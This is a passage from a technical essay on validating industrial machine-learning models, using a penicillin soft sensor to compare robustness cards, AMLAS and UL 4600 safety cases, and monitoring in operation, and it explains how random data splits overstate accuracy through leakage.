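The error on the later test period is the baseline for the scenarios. Suppose, for example, that a penicillin soft sensor has an error of 0.6 g/L on randomly selected test windows, 1.0 g/L on later batches, and 1.5 g/L on the same later batches with a simulated drift in the pH probe. The drift adds 0.5 g/L. If the engineers had used the random split as their baseline, they would have attributed an increase of 0.9 g/L to the drift, although 0.4 g/L of it came from other changes between the two periods. They might then buy a better probe and get less improvement than they expected.

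The ODD guides the choice of scenarios. If it includes operator control, the catalogue should have a scenario for it, because Zong and colleagues trained an LSTM on recipe batches and its error nearly tripled under operator control. It also makes sense to test near and slightly beyond the limits of the ODD, such as the highest permitted feed rate, to see whether the diagnostics raise an alarm before the estimates become useless.

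The results can also lead the developers to change the ODD. A team that finds such an increase could improve the model or restrict it to recipe batches. The restriction is valid only if the plant can enforce it, for instance by switching off the estimate when an operator takes over the feed.

Scenarios test both a model's accuracy and its uncertainty estimates, either of which can fail without the other. This table gives invented figures for a soft sensor that produces 90% intervals for the same later batches under different conditions.

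| Condition | Mean absolute error (g/L) | Degradation (g/L) | Interval coverage | Average interval width (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1.0 | – | 90% | 4.1 |
| pH probe drifts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 4.1 |
| Off-gas readings missing | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90% | 6.6 |

The soft sensor's error is slightly larger when off-gas readings are missing than when the probe drifts, but the drifting probe is more dangerous for the operator. When the readings are missing, the intervals widen and still contain 90% of the true values, so the operator can see that the estimate is poor and wait for the laboratory result. When the probe drifts, the intervals look the same as usual, but 28% of the true values lie outside them instead of 10%. A calibration test on undisturbed batches alone would have missed this, as would a scenario test that measured only the error. Average coverage over the three conditions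 is 84%, which might hide the problem.

These connections are a reason to require all the parts together. A vendor who offers a temporal split without scenarios, or calibrated intervals without an ODD, has left out information the buyer needs to interpret the rest.

### The penicillin card

Windmann and colleagues tried the protocol on an LSTM soft sensor for penicillin, using simulated data from IndPenSim. The model's card lists the provider, a contact address, the time of the report and a 32-character model identifier. The stated use is research and benchmarking on simulated fermentations, including developing and comparing soft sensors. The card rules out use in production and using the estimates to directly control the process.

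The stress tests cover sensor noise, missing channels and injected faults. They omit long periods of fouling (deposits that build up on equipment), rare mechanical faults, and disturbances in the feeds before they reach the vessel, all of which appear in the list of limitations. The list also includes the risk that a finite set of scenarios on synthetic data will miss the variability of real fermentations and the peculiarities of a plant's own instruments. A buyer whose most common problem is fouled probes would learn from the list that nobody has tested the model for it, which a low overall error would not reveal.

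The data are a reasonable choice for a first trial. According to *Industrial-scale penicillin simulation*, from the European industrial biotechnology network IBISBA, the simulator's developers gave it the control settings recorded in real batches and compared its output with the online and laboratory measurements from the same batches. This is good evidence that the simulator can reproduce those fermentations, but weaker evidence about faults, because its programmers decided how a simulated pH probe drifts.

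Windmann and colleagues found that most of the effort went into structuring the data and the scenarios. This fits the protocol, since software libraries provide the LSTM, but someone has to decide what counts as a batch, which conditions belong in the ODD and what a realistic fault looks like. The first card for a process may therefore take a lot of work, but a plant that later wants to compare the LSTM with XGBoost could reuse the same split, ODD and catalogue. A plant with many different processes would save less work.

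### What a complete card leaves open

The case study shows that a team can fill in the card, but not that models with better cards do better in service. The team completed one card, for one model on simulated data, and validated the estimates only offline. They didn't compare the card's figures with results from later real operation, or compare the decisions engineers made with the card and without it.

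To establish the link, researchers would need cards for a few dozen models before installation and a record of each model's errors afterwards. They could then check whether the scenario results predict those errors better than a single test on later data does. Part of this could be done in IndPenSim, with one team preparing the cards and another generating a year of batches with faults the first team had not seen. Until someone runs such a study, the argument for the card rests on the plausibility of its parts and the reasons for combining them.

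Windmann and colleagues state that the card is not sufficient for high-risk systems, and the penicillin card includes a note that the report alone does not meet the requirements of the AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration or a company's internal governance. The protocol links its fields to duties in the Act, so a completed card can support an application for approval, but the applicant also needs other evidence.

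One could also object to the uniform list itself. *Lost in Vagueness* argues for standards that depend on context, and doubts that a single extension of the existing standard could be detailed enough for the variety of AI systems. A fault that matters in a fermenter may not matter in a wind turbine. The IARC deals with this by fixing the fields and letting developers supply the content, so a fermenter and a turbine both need a scenario catalogue, but with different scenarios.

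This answer is sensible, but it brings back some of the freedom that the list was supposed to remove. Suppose two vendors of penicillin soft sensors both complete every field. One tests a pH drift of 0.05 and reports a degradation of 0.1 g/L, while the other tests a drift of 0.5 and reports 0.9 g/L. The first card looks better, but the second vendor ran the more demanding test and may well have the better model. A plant can solve the problem by writing the ODD and the scenarios itself and giving them to both vendors. The vendors' cards would then be comparable with each other, though still not with the card of a model for another process. Small plants, which would gain most from a ready-made list, may lack the expertise to do this.

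The fixed list is therefore most convincing as a minimum. It prevents a vendor from leaving out a whole kind of evidence without saying so, but it can't ensure that each kind is rigorous enough.

### Compared with a benchmark report

A benchmark report and a card serve different decisions, which explains most of the differences in how people produce them.

| | Benchmark report | Fixed list of evidence, as in the IARC |
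|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which model is most accurate across many tasks? | How does this model perform in its intended use, and under which conditions does it get worse? |
| Data | Public datasets, the same for every model | Data from the process in question, recorded or simulated |
| Split | Set by the benchmark, often with the end of each series as test data | By time or by group, with purge gaps where needed |
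| Unit of reporting | A score per model, usually relative to a naive forecast | Each metric for each scenario, with errors in the units of the process |
| Averaging | Across datasets or tasks | Within each scenario; any overall score is an addition |
| Treatment of uncertainty | A score for probabilistic forecasts, averaged over tasks | Uncertainty metrics on undisturbed data and again on each scenario |
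| Decision served | Which models to shortlist | Whether to use a model, and under what conditions |

The contrast is only partial, because some benchmarks offer more than average scores. The forecasting benchmark *TIME* stores the predictions for every test window, so users can examine how a model handles particular patterns. *Quantifying Robustness* and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* go further and test every model with the same faults. This solves the problem of the two vendors with different pH drifts, but no particular plant has chosen the faults. A plant could use such a benchmark to drop the models that fail badly on common sensor faults, and then spend its effort on a catalogue for the two or three that remain.

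## The cases for a safety argument and for evidence from operation

A fixed list requires the same kinds of evidence whatever harm a model could do. People who hold the third view start from the harm and look for evidence that the model won't cause it too often. They write this up as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the supporting evidence and assumptions. If the claim concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

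Holders of the fourth view doubt that anything done before installation can justify much confidence.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and provides a template argument for each. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues explain the stages using the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

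In stage 1, engineers decide how much the component must contribute to preventing each hazard of the whole system. For example, a car that misses a stop sign may cause a collision. The tolerable number of misses depends on how many signs the car meets and how many camera frames it gets of each, and the distance at which it must see a sign depends on its speed and brakes. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. They also limit false detections to less than 1% of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

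Stage 2 turns these requirements into something developers can measure on a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the predicted positions. The model must score at least 0.90, even in rain, fog, glare and darkness and with damaged or partly hidden signs. This threshold is a weak point in the example because a model could reach 0.90 with very few false detections but too many missed signs. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must show that the threshold satisfies the original requirements, but they don't do the calculation.

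Stage 3 concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The images in the example came from Germany and the car was for British roads, so the developers had to remove signs that don't exist in Britain. Too few images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. They need three separate sets, one for development, one for their own tests and one for verification, which they never see. The verification set contains an unusually large share of difficult cases. Hawkins and colleagues want it hidden because developers who know the cases can fix only those and leave the underlying weakness in place.

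In stage 4, the developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and pick one using their own test set. In stage 5, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement at least once, by testing or by mathematical proof. In an illustrative graph, the stop-sign detector's score drops below 0.90 once the fog exceeds 0.5 on the scale used. The detector passes only if the engineers can argue that fog on its roads will normally be thinner than that.

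In Stage 6, engineers put the model into the system and test the two together. They predict the errors that the model will still make and design the system to tolerate them. They also monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector was developed for daylight should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and it mainly addresses models that learn to classify from a fixed set of labelled data. York's separate guidance for the whole system has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* explains.

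### From an early harvest to a pass mark

The same steps work for the penicillin soft sensor, although an early harvest costs money and doesn't endanger anyone. Suppose the plant sometimes needs a vessel back early and lets operators end a batch once the soft sensor shows 22 g/L. The minimum yield of 2,000 kg corresponds to 20 g/L. If the soft sensor reads more than 2 g/L too high at that moment, the operators harvest a batch below the minimum yield.

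Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to consider other safeguards, including the people involved, when they allocate requirements. In this plant, the operators compare the estimate with the latest laboratory value before they harvest. If this check stops four out of five wrong harvests, the plant can accept five over-readings in 100 batches and still have only one wrong harvest.

| Step | Content (invented for illustration) |
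|---|---|
| Hazard | Operators harvest a batch with less than 2,000 kg because the estimate is too high |
| Requirement on the system | This happens in at most 1 of 100 batches |
| Requirement on the soft sensor | It causes at most 5 such decisions in 100 batches, of which the operators' check stops 4 |
| Requirement on the model | When the estimate first reaches 22 g/L, the true value is at least 20 g/L in 95% of batches, in every permitted control mode and with a pH probe that has drifted by up to 0.2 |
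| Test | On batches the developers have not seen, take a laboratory sample when the estimate first reaches 22 g/L |
| Pass mark | No over-reading above 2 g/L in 59 batches, or at most one in 93 |

The requirement determines the pass mark. If the model over-read in 5% of batches, the probability of no over-reading in *n* batches would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. A plant that completes 26 batches a year needs more than two years to collect 59. The plant can't repeat this for every control mode and pH probe state, so it would have to run some tests in a simulator and argue that the simulator is realistic enough.

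A fixed list such as the Industrial AI Robustness Card could have missed the most important measurement here. Developers filling in the card would probably report a mean absolute error, which treats an estimate 2 g/L too low the same as one 2 g/L too high and averages over the whole batch. They would also have no reason to examine the operators' check, on which the calculation depends. If the operators trust the soft sensor so much that they catch only half the errors, five over-readings lead to two or three wrong harvests instead of one.

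Other items would be unnecessary. If operators see a single number and the harvest rule uses nothing else, calibrated intervals have no effect on this hazard. If the control system blanks the estimate whenever an off-gas reading is missing, the plant needs to test that the blanking works, but not how accurate the model is without off-gas data. An error of 1 g/L on the second day doesn't matter either, because nobody would harvest then.

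However, such an argument only leads to evidence about hazards that someone has thought of. This one leaves out a new fungus strain, which could make the estimate wrong in every batch. A card with a required field for the ODD would at least have prompted the developers to name the strain. AMLAS states this dependence in its top-level template, which assumes that engineers have identified the system's safety requirements correctly. Evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere. The translation into requirements is also difficult. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

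### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is built around a safety case, as AMLAS is. But it covers the whole product over its lifetime, including maintenance, and lists many topics that the case must either address or justify leaving out. It doesn't prescribe a design or set numerical pass marks for performance. An independent assessor checks the case, and the manufacturer must define safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to show whether the case's claims still hold.

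For the penicillin plant, AMLAS would be more useful for getting from the hazard to the figure of 59 batches, while the prompts in a standard like UL 4600 would be more useful for noticing that the argument doesn't cover what happens after a technician replaces the pH probe. A plant's staff could use both, writing the argument first and then checking it against the prompts for omissions.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

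The developers who write a safety argument usually also choose the evidence for it. They want the model to pass, and they can make that easier at many points in the argument. In the harvest example, they could assume that operators catch nine out of ten errors. The soft sensor would then be allowed to over-read in 10% of batches, and the test would need 29 batches instead of 59, but the case would look just as orderly.

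AMLAS addresses this partly by requiring developers to justify their data, choice of model and verification method in writing, so a reviewer can ask where the nine out of ten came from. A test score alone gives the reviewer no basis for that question. Hiding the verification data from the developers also removes one of their choices. But Hawkins and colleagues leave the degree of independence between developers and verifiers to judgement. They advise that it should be in proportion to how critical the model is, and that separate teams or organisations may be necessary. A soft-sensor vendor could therefore decide that an immediate colleague of the developer is independent enough.

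As with the scenarios on a card, the plant can reduce this problem by setting the hazards, tolerable rates and pass marks itself. It can also withhold the verification batches until the vendor has delivered the final model. The plant will still have its own bias if it has already paid for the model. An outside reviewer helps only if they know enough about fermentation to question the assumptions, which makes a good review expensive.

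### How long a model must run without failure

The fourth view rests on the worry that no affordable set of tests is long or varied enough. DNV sells assurance services, and its *AssuranceOps* is an undated account of its own approach. *AssuranceOps* argues that testing before deployment rarely satisfies the people accountable for safety, who also want evidence that the system stays acceptable as it changes.

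Assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then

P(no failure in *T* hours) = e^(−*λT*)

Suppose the engineers want 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, the probability of a clean record should be at most 5%:

e^(−*T*/10,000) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 hours

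That is 3.4 years of continuous running without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years. A penicillin vessel spends only about 6,000 hours a year fermenting, so it would need five years even without a failure. One year of 26 good harvests supports only the claim that fewer than about 11% of harvests go wrong.

Two papers from 1993 apply this reasoning to ordinary software whose failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish the very low failure rates such systems need. For a rate of one in a billion hours, the formula gives about 340,000 years of testing. They also rejected the apparent shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. That is valid only if the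 programs fail independently, and showing that they do takes as much testing as before. The same objection applies in a plant that uses an LSTM and an XGBoost model to check each other, because the two may well be wrong together if both rely on the same drifting pH probe.

Littlewood and Strigini show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, if engineers know nothing about the failure rate beforehand, a system that has run for *T* hours without failure has a probability of roughly *T*/(*T* + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is only about one half. Strong claims about long future periods need either a much longer record or good evidence of another kind.

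An hour of operation in the plant counts for no more in the formula than an hour of equally realistic testing. Operating conditions are real and the hours accumulate anyway, but waiting to see whether serious failures occur is unacceptable. The calculation is thus most useful for failures that are moderately rare and not catastrophic, like a lost batch. It also applies to only one version of a model. If the plant retrains the soft sensor every spring, the count starts again each time, unless the engineers can argue that the old version's record still applies to the new one.

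### Models that get worse with age

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but an industrial model may become less accurate as the plant moves away from its training data. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four common types of model, including a linear model and a neural network, on each of 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. For each of the 128 combinations, the researchers trained models on past data, checked that they worked well at first, and measured their errors at later and later dates without retraining. Performance deteriorated with age in 91% of the combinations. Some models got slowly worse, others failed abruptly after a long stable period, and different models could age differently on the same data.

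The study can't show that 91% of all machine-learning models degrade, though people often quote the figure that way. Four models trained on one dataset aren't four independent cases, none of the four fields was manufacturing, the models are several years old, and a model can deteriorate measurably and still be good enough. Pfab and Rothering's later results on circuit boards also suggest that models degrade, but they aren't a replication of the study. Together with the decline of the impurity soft sensor, these findings give a plant enough reason to expect some deterioration, but not enough evidence to predict when the penicillin soft sensor will need retraining.

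### Shadow operation and drift monitoring

Shadow operation lets a plant collect evidence from real conditions before the model can do harm. The model receives live data and produces estimates, but nobody acts on them. Hawkins and colleagues list it in stage 6 as one way to test a model's integration, while another stable system does the actual work. The safety-argument view therefore already includes testing in operation. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a short guidance page, also accepts operating the system itself as one way to test the learned algorithm.

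For the penicillin soft sensor, shadow operation would show whether the data links work and whether the live readings are prepared in the same way as the training data. The plant could also run the harvest test during shadow operation. When the hidden estimate reaches 22 g/L, someone takes a sample and the batch continues as usual, so the plant learns, without losing any penicillin, whether it would have harvested too early. In a year it would get 26 of these results and almost 500 routine comparisons with the laboratory. The routine comparisons are less informative than the same number of independent ones, because an error that lasts for a whole batch affects all 19 of its samples.

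Shadow operation provides no evidence of how people or controllers respond to the estimates. Operators never see the soft sensor, so the shadow record can't be used to tell whether they would trust it too much. The record also lacks the feedback loop that arises once a controller acts on the estimates.

Engineers continue to monitor the model after installation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on how to do this. It distinguishes two forms of distribution shift: data drift, a change in the inputs, and concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and target. Either can gradually reduce accuracy. Engineers can detect this loss directly by comparing estimates with true values, but the true values are often unavailable in operation. Monitoring systems therefore commonly measure drift in the inputs or in the model's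 outputs instead.

The soft sensor is fairly easy to check in operation because a laboratory value arrives every 12 hours. The circuit-board model is much harder to check. People recheck only the boards it holds back, so the plant soon learns about false alarms but not about missed defects. The plant would have to inspect a random sample of released boards or rely on monitoring the inputs for drift. Monitoring the inputs could miss the effect of a new strain, and it can also raise false alarms, because inputs can shift without affecting the estimates.

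### Performance in each situation

A long record from operation may still contain very little about the conditions that matter. CUBICS, a method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, deals with this by keeping a separate record for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD by conditions such as weather and time of day, and count the model's successes and failures in every combination. They then estimate the probability of success as

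*E* = (*r* + *aW*) / (*n* + *W*)

Here *r* is the number of successes in *n* trials, *a* is the estimate before any data, and *W* is the weight given to that prior estimate. With the usual values, *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 2, the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The remaining uncertainty is *W*/(*n* + *W*), which is 1 with no data and shrinks as *n* grows.

They tried this on an object detector for driving, with images from a public dataset. The table shows how often the detector found the people in the images.

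| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people, which the seemingly precise overall figure does not show. With so few cases, the plausible range for the detection rate is wide, roughly 0.10 to 0.44 under the method's own assumptions. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there. Restricting use first seems the better choice, since even the top of the range is far below the daytime figure. The range may be too narrow, though, because several of the 22 people could appear in the same image and be missed for the same reason.

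The method would also limit what the penicillin plant could claim from a year of shadow operation. Suppose none of 26 batches had an over-reading at 22 g/L, and that 20 of them followed the recipe, five were under operator control and one used a new nutrient supplier. The pooled estimate of success is 0.96. The separate estimates are 0.95 for the recipe, 0.86 for operator control and 0.67 for the new supplier, where the uncertainty is also 0.67. The perfect record therefore gives the plant some evidence about its recipe batches but almost none about the new supplier.

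Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS for data from operation, but they have tested it only in a simulation and on this recorded set of images. Nobody has shown yet that it leads to better decisions in service. It needs yes-or-no outcomes, so a soft sensor's errors have to be converted into passes and failures. The number of situations grows quickly with each added condition, so many of them have almost no data. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that old observations count as much as new ones, so a model that has begun to degrade could keep a good estimate for a long time. CUBICS also has no record for situations that nobody has defined, which is the same gap as in the safety argument.

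### Keeping the argument up to date

Some recent work joins the two views by feeding data from operation back into the assurance case. DNV calls its version AssuranceOps. It says teams often write an assurance case late and update it only occasionally, until it no longer describes the system. In AssuranceOps, engineers attach each piece of evidence to a claim and review the claim after any relevant event, such as retraining or a monitoring alarm. They then decide which tests to repeat and which results they can reuse. In DNV's example, the claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog depends on the vision model coping with poor visibility and on the navigation system remaining robust. A new vision model affects the first part of that argument but may leave the second intact.

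The harvest example shows how such an update could help. Suppose that after a year the plant's records show that operators catch only half of the over-readings, not the four out of five assumed in the safety argument. To keep wrong harvests at 1 in 100 batches, the soft sensor must now over-read in no more than 2% of batches, down from 5%. Showing this takes 149 test batches without an over-reading, so the old result from 59 is no longer enough. Ordinary drift monitoring would have raised no alarm, because the model hasn't changed and its error may still be as low as before.

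*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for robots and vehicles. Each component would have a contract stating the conditions it assumes and the properties its outputs should have, and engineers would revise the contract as evidence from operation comes in. The paper is a research agenda, and DNV's account describes a service the company has an interest in selling. Neither compares plants that update their assurance cases continuously with plants that don't, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

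### What monitoring needs before it can start

Critics of the fourth view reply that monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. Suppose the penicillin plant raises an alarm only after three high estimates in a row, to avoid reacting to a single bad sample. With a sample every 12 hours and a result 4 hours later, the alarm comes between 28 and 40 hours after a sudden fault. The operators might harvest the batch in that time. Monitoring the inputs isn't necessarily faster. In IndPenSim, the alarm for the drifting pH probe came about 54 hours after the drift began.

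Monitoring also needs a baseline. If the soft sensor's average error over the past month is 1.4 g/L, the engineers can't tell whether this is bad without knowing what error to expect. If the error was 1.3 g/L when they tested the model on later batches before installation, they would probably carry on, but if it was 0.8 g/L, they should investigate. The test has to resemble later use, because an over-optimistic baseline would cause constant false alarms. The engineers also need a stated ODD, however they set its limits, to tell whether a model is failing or being used outside its intended conditions.

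Supporters of evidence from operation can accept all this and still regard the tests before installation as a starting point. Their position is strongest where the plant has a fallback. Zheng and colleagues describe a monitor that watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour. The penicillin operators can fall back on laboratory values, which were good enough to run the plant before the soft sensor arrived, so a late alarm is tolerable as long as the batch is still in the vessel. The circuit-board plant has no such fallback once a defective board has left for the customer.

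## Does splitting data by time predict later performance better?

Engineers need a test error close to the error in later use, whether they are filling in a model card, writing a safety argument or monitoring a model in the plant. They most often pick test records at random. Supporters of temporal splits argue that this makes industrial models look better than they are, and that testing on later records gives a more accurate estimate. The evidence mostly supports them for data that drift. But a temporal split can also leak test information into training, and it doesn't answer every question engineers have about a model.

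### How leakage happens

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, which found that leakage had affected at least 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. Leakage is the use of information that a model would not have in practice. For example, some models predicted high blood pressure from records that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Leakage in industrial data is usually less obvious.

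Overlapping windows leak information between training and test data most directly. Neighbouring windows of the penicillin soft sensor share 119 of their 120 time steps. If engineers randomly assign 80% of the windows to training and the rest to testing, the probability that both neighbours of a test window are also test windows is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. About 96% of the test windows therefore have a near-copy in training. Penicillin concentration changes little in the 12 minutes between neighbouring windows, so a model that simply returned the target of the most similar training window would score well. If only real laboratory values serve as targets, the labelled windows are 12 hours apart, but neighbours still share half their readings.

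Records from one batch can leak information between training and test sets even if they don't overlap. Each batch has its peculiarities, such as the amount of fungus at the start or a slight offset in a probe. A flexible model can learn to identify the batch from these and associate it with roughly how much penicillin it produced, which helps on other records from that batch but not on next month's batches. Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 48 simulated bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft. Three features indicated a fault, and 48 others only identified the bearing. The best possible accuracy from the fault features was 90.3%. Logistic regression exceeded this on new samples from bearings in its training data, which it could only do by using the features that identified them. On bearings outside the training data, a simple decision tree was more accurate than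 logistic regression once the training data included at least four bearings.

Preprocessing leaks information from the test data when engineers fit it to the whole dataset before splitting. For example, they often put sensors on a common scale by subtracting each sensor's average reading. If that average includes next year's batches, the scaled training data contain some information about later drift that nobody could have known at the time. This effect may be small, but using the test data to choose an alarm threshold can make a large difference. In Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board study, an XGBoost model with the best threshold in hindsight could have spared people from checking about 92% of the good boards while missing no more than 1% of defects. With a threshold set beforehand, it spared them from checking 60% and missed 1.5% of defects, exceeding the 1% limit.

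Late labels complicate splitting data by time stamp. A penicillin result takes four hours, so engineers who retrain a model at noon can't use the 10 a.m. sample, even though its time stamp is before noon. *Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers* (2025) deals with such delays by including a reading in the training data only if the container had finished that leg of its journey before the cutoff date.

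The delay can also distort the test data. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a plan to split completed trials by start date. Among the trials that had started most recently, only the short ones had finished, so the test set would have contained too many short trials. The researchers sorted the trials by completion date instead. A plant could make the same mistake by testing a maintenance model on machines it installed last year that have already failed, because those are all early failures.

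### How wide the gap has to be

A temporal split doesn't remove all of these problems. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, points out that windows can still include data from both sides of the split, and that developers may still fit the scaling to all the data or set thresholds on the test data.

Engineers have to drop 119 windows at the boundary because each window is 120 steps long. Suppose the training period ends with step 1,000. The last window entirely in training starts at step 881, and the first entirely in the test period starts at step 1,001. The windows that start at steps 882 to 1,000 contain readings from both periods. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) avoids such windows by cutting the record into chunks first and forming windows only inside a chunk.

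This removes shared readings, but data on either side of the gap can still reflect the same disturbance, because its effects can last much longer than the window. Suppose the effect of an unusually rich sugar feed halves every two days. After a gap of one day, about 70% of it remains. It takes 8.6 days to fall below 5%, almost as long as a 230-hour batch, so it would be simpler to keep whole batches together. But a shipment of raw material that lasts a month would still link several batches.

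Windmann and colleagues recommend a purge gap but don't set its length. Engineers could base it on how long the model's errors stay correlated. A plant with 26 batches a year has to keep the gap short, though, since dropping three batches removes more than a tenth of a year's data.

### Later slices of the circuit-board data

The false-call study is the most direct industrial evidence on the value of a temporal split, because Pfab and Rothering tested the same trained models on both randomly held-out data and later data. They cut a chronological dataset of solder-joint measurements in half. They built the models on a random 80% of the first half and used the remaining 20% as the test set. They divided the second half into five successive slices, each as large as that test set.

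The data clearly changed over time. When Pfab and Rothering plotted them in two dimensions, some clusters appeared only in certain periods. This may be because test engineers adjust what the inspection measures and which values it accepts.

The two models that passed the random test were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a balanced random forest, which adjusts for the small number of defects. The published figures also allow a rough test of the temporal split. The table treats the first later slice as a temporal test set and the next four as the model's later use, with plain averages of the published values for those four.

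| | Balanced random forest | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects: random test | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Missed defects: first later slice | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Missed defects: next four slices | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Good boards spared a recheck: random test | 80% | 90% |
| Good boards spared a recheck: first later slice | 68% | 67% |
| Good boards spared a recheck: next four slices | 58% | 58% |

The random test underestimated the later share of missed defects by 7 and 12 percentage points for the two models, and the temporal test by 1 and 3. A plant that allowed at most 1% missed defects would have installed both models after the random test and neither after the temporal one. The temporal test still overestimated performance on every measure, and it did not show that the models would clear only about 40% of the good boards in the last slice without a human check.

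These results come from a single dataset and two closely related models, and defects are so rare that a few boards could shift the percentages noticeably. Even so, for missed defects, the gap between the random test and later use is larger than the variation among the later slices. The result is less clear for the share of good boards spared a recheck, which varies more between slices (from about 40% to 78%) than it does between the random test and later use.

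### Other comparisons of the two splits

Data from a Canadian icebreaker show a similar failure. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the ship's fuel consumption from its speed, its draught, the wind and the waves. They had about 3.88 million records, taken once a second between August 2024 and June 2025. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

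When the same records were split chronologically instead of randomly, *R*² fell from 0.99 to −0.36 for a random forest and from 0.98 to −0.10 for XGBoost, so both were worse than predicting the average. An engineer who relied on the random split would have chosen one of the worst models. The regularised linear models improved with the chronological split, and a formula with three fitted coefficients, based on the ship's draught and the cube of its speed, beat every tuned tree-based model that used the same speed signal.

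The sampling rate makes this an extreme case. Readings taken one second apart are almost identical, while readings taken 12 minutes apart from a penicillin vessel differ a little more. Chittamuru and colleagues note that random splitting causes comparatively little trouble with daily reports.

*TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular data on topics such as house prices and delivery times, compares three temporal splits with three random splits of the same size. The ranking of the models and the gaps between them differed between the two kinds of split. Models that combine decision trees did relatively better on the random splits, possibly because they exploited leakage.

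Temporal splits don't always give the lower score, because later cases are sometimes easier to predict. *Investigation of a Data Split Strategy Involving the Time Axis* (2022) used six methods and nine datasets to predict the side effects of drugs. Random splits usually gave higher scores, but on one dataset all six methods did better with the temporal split.

### Later data from the same bearing

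A later test set isn't enough if the model must work on new equipment. Vieira and colleagues tested this on three public collections of bearing vibrations, from the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University. Earlier studies had also found lower scores on new bearings, but they had removed those bearings from the training data, so their models also learned from fewer examples. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training a neural network once and changing only the test data.

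The table gives the average AUROC over the fault types when the network received vibration frequencies as input. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Bearings not in training | Training bearings under another load, speed or fault severity | Final part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 90.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Case Western | 64.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

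For the last column, the network was trained on the first 75% or 80% of each recording and tested on the rest. This is a temporal split because each recording's test readings came after its training readings. A maintenance engineer can learn almost nothing from the perfect scores about how the network would perform on a replacement bearing. The increase in the middle column is smaller for Ottawa partly because only the severe faults in that test set came from bearings also used in training.

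Cutting recordings into chunks before forming windows doesn't solve this either. The bearing results suggest that a model could still recognise a machine if chunks from it end up in both the training and test sets.

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one didn't explain its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%. The split also matters when choosing a model. In a separate experiment with new bearings from the Case Western data, a random forest scored 85% and the neural network 75%, although many researchers use only neural networks.

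### Matching the split to the claim

The right split depends on what the plant wants to claim about the model. The table uses the penicillin soft sensor as an example.

| Claim | Split | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It will work next year | Train on three years of batches and test on the fourth, with a purge gap | Changes that occur after the test year |
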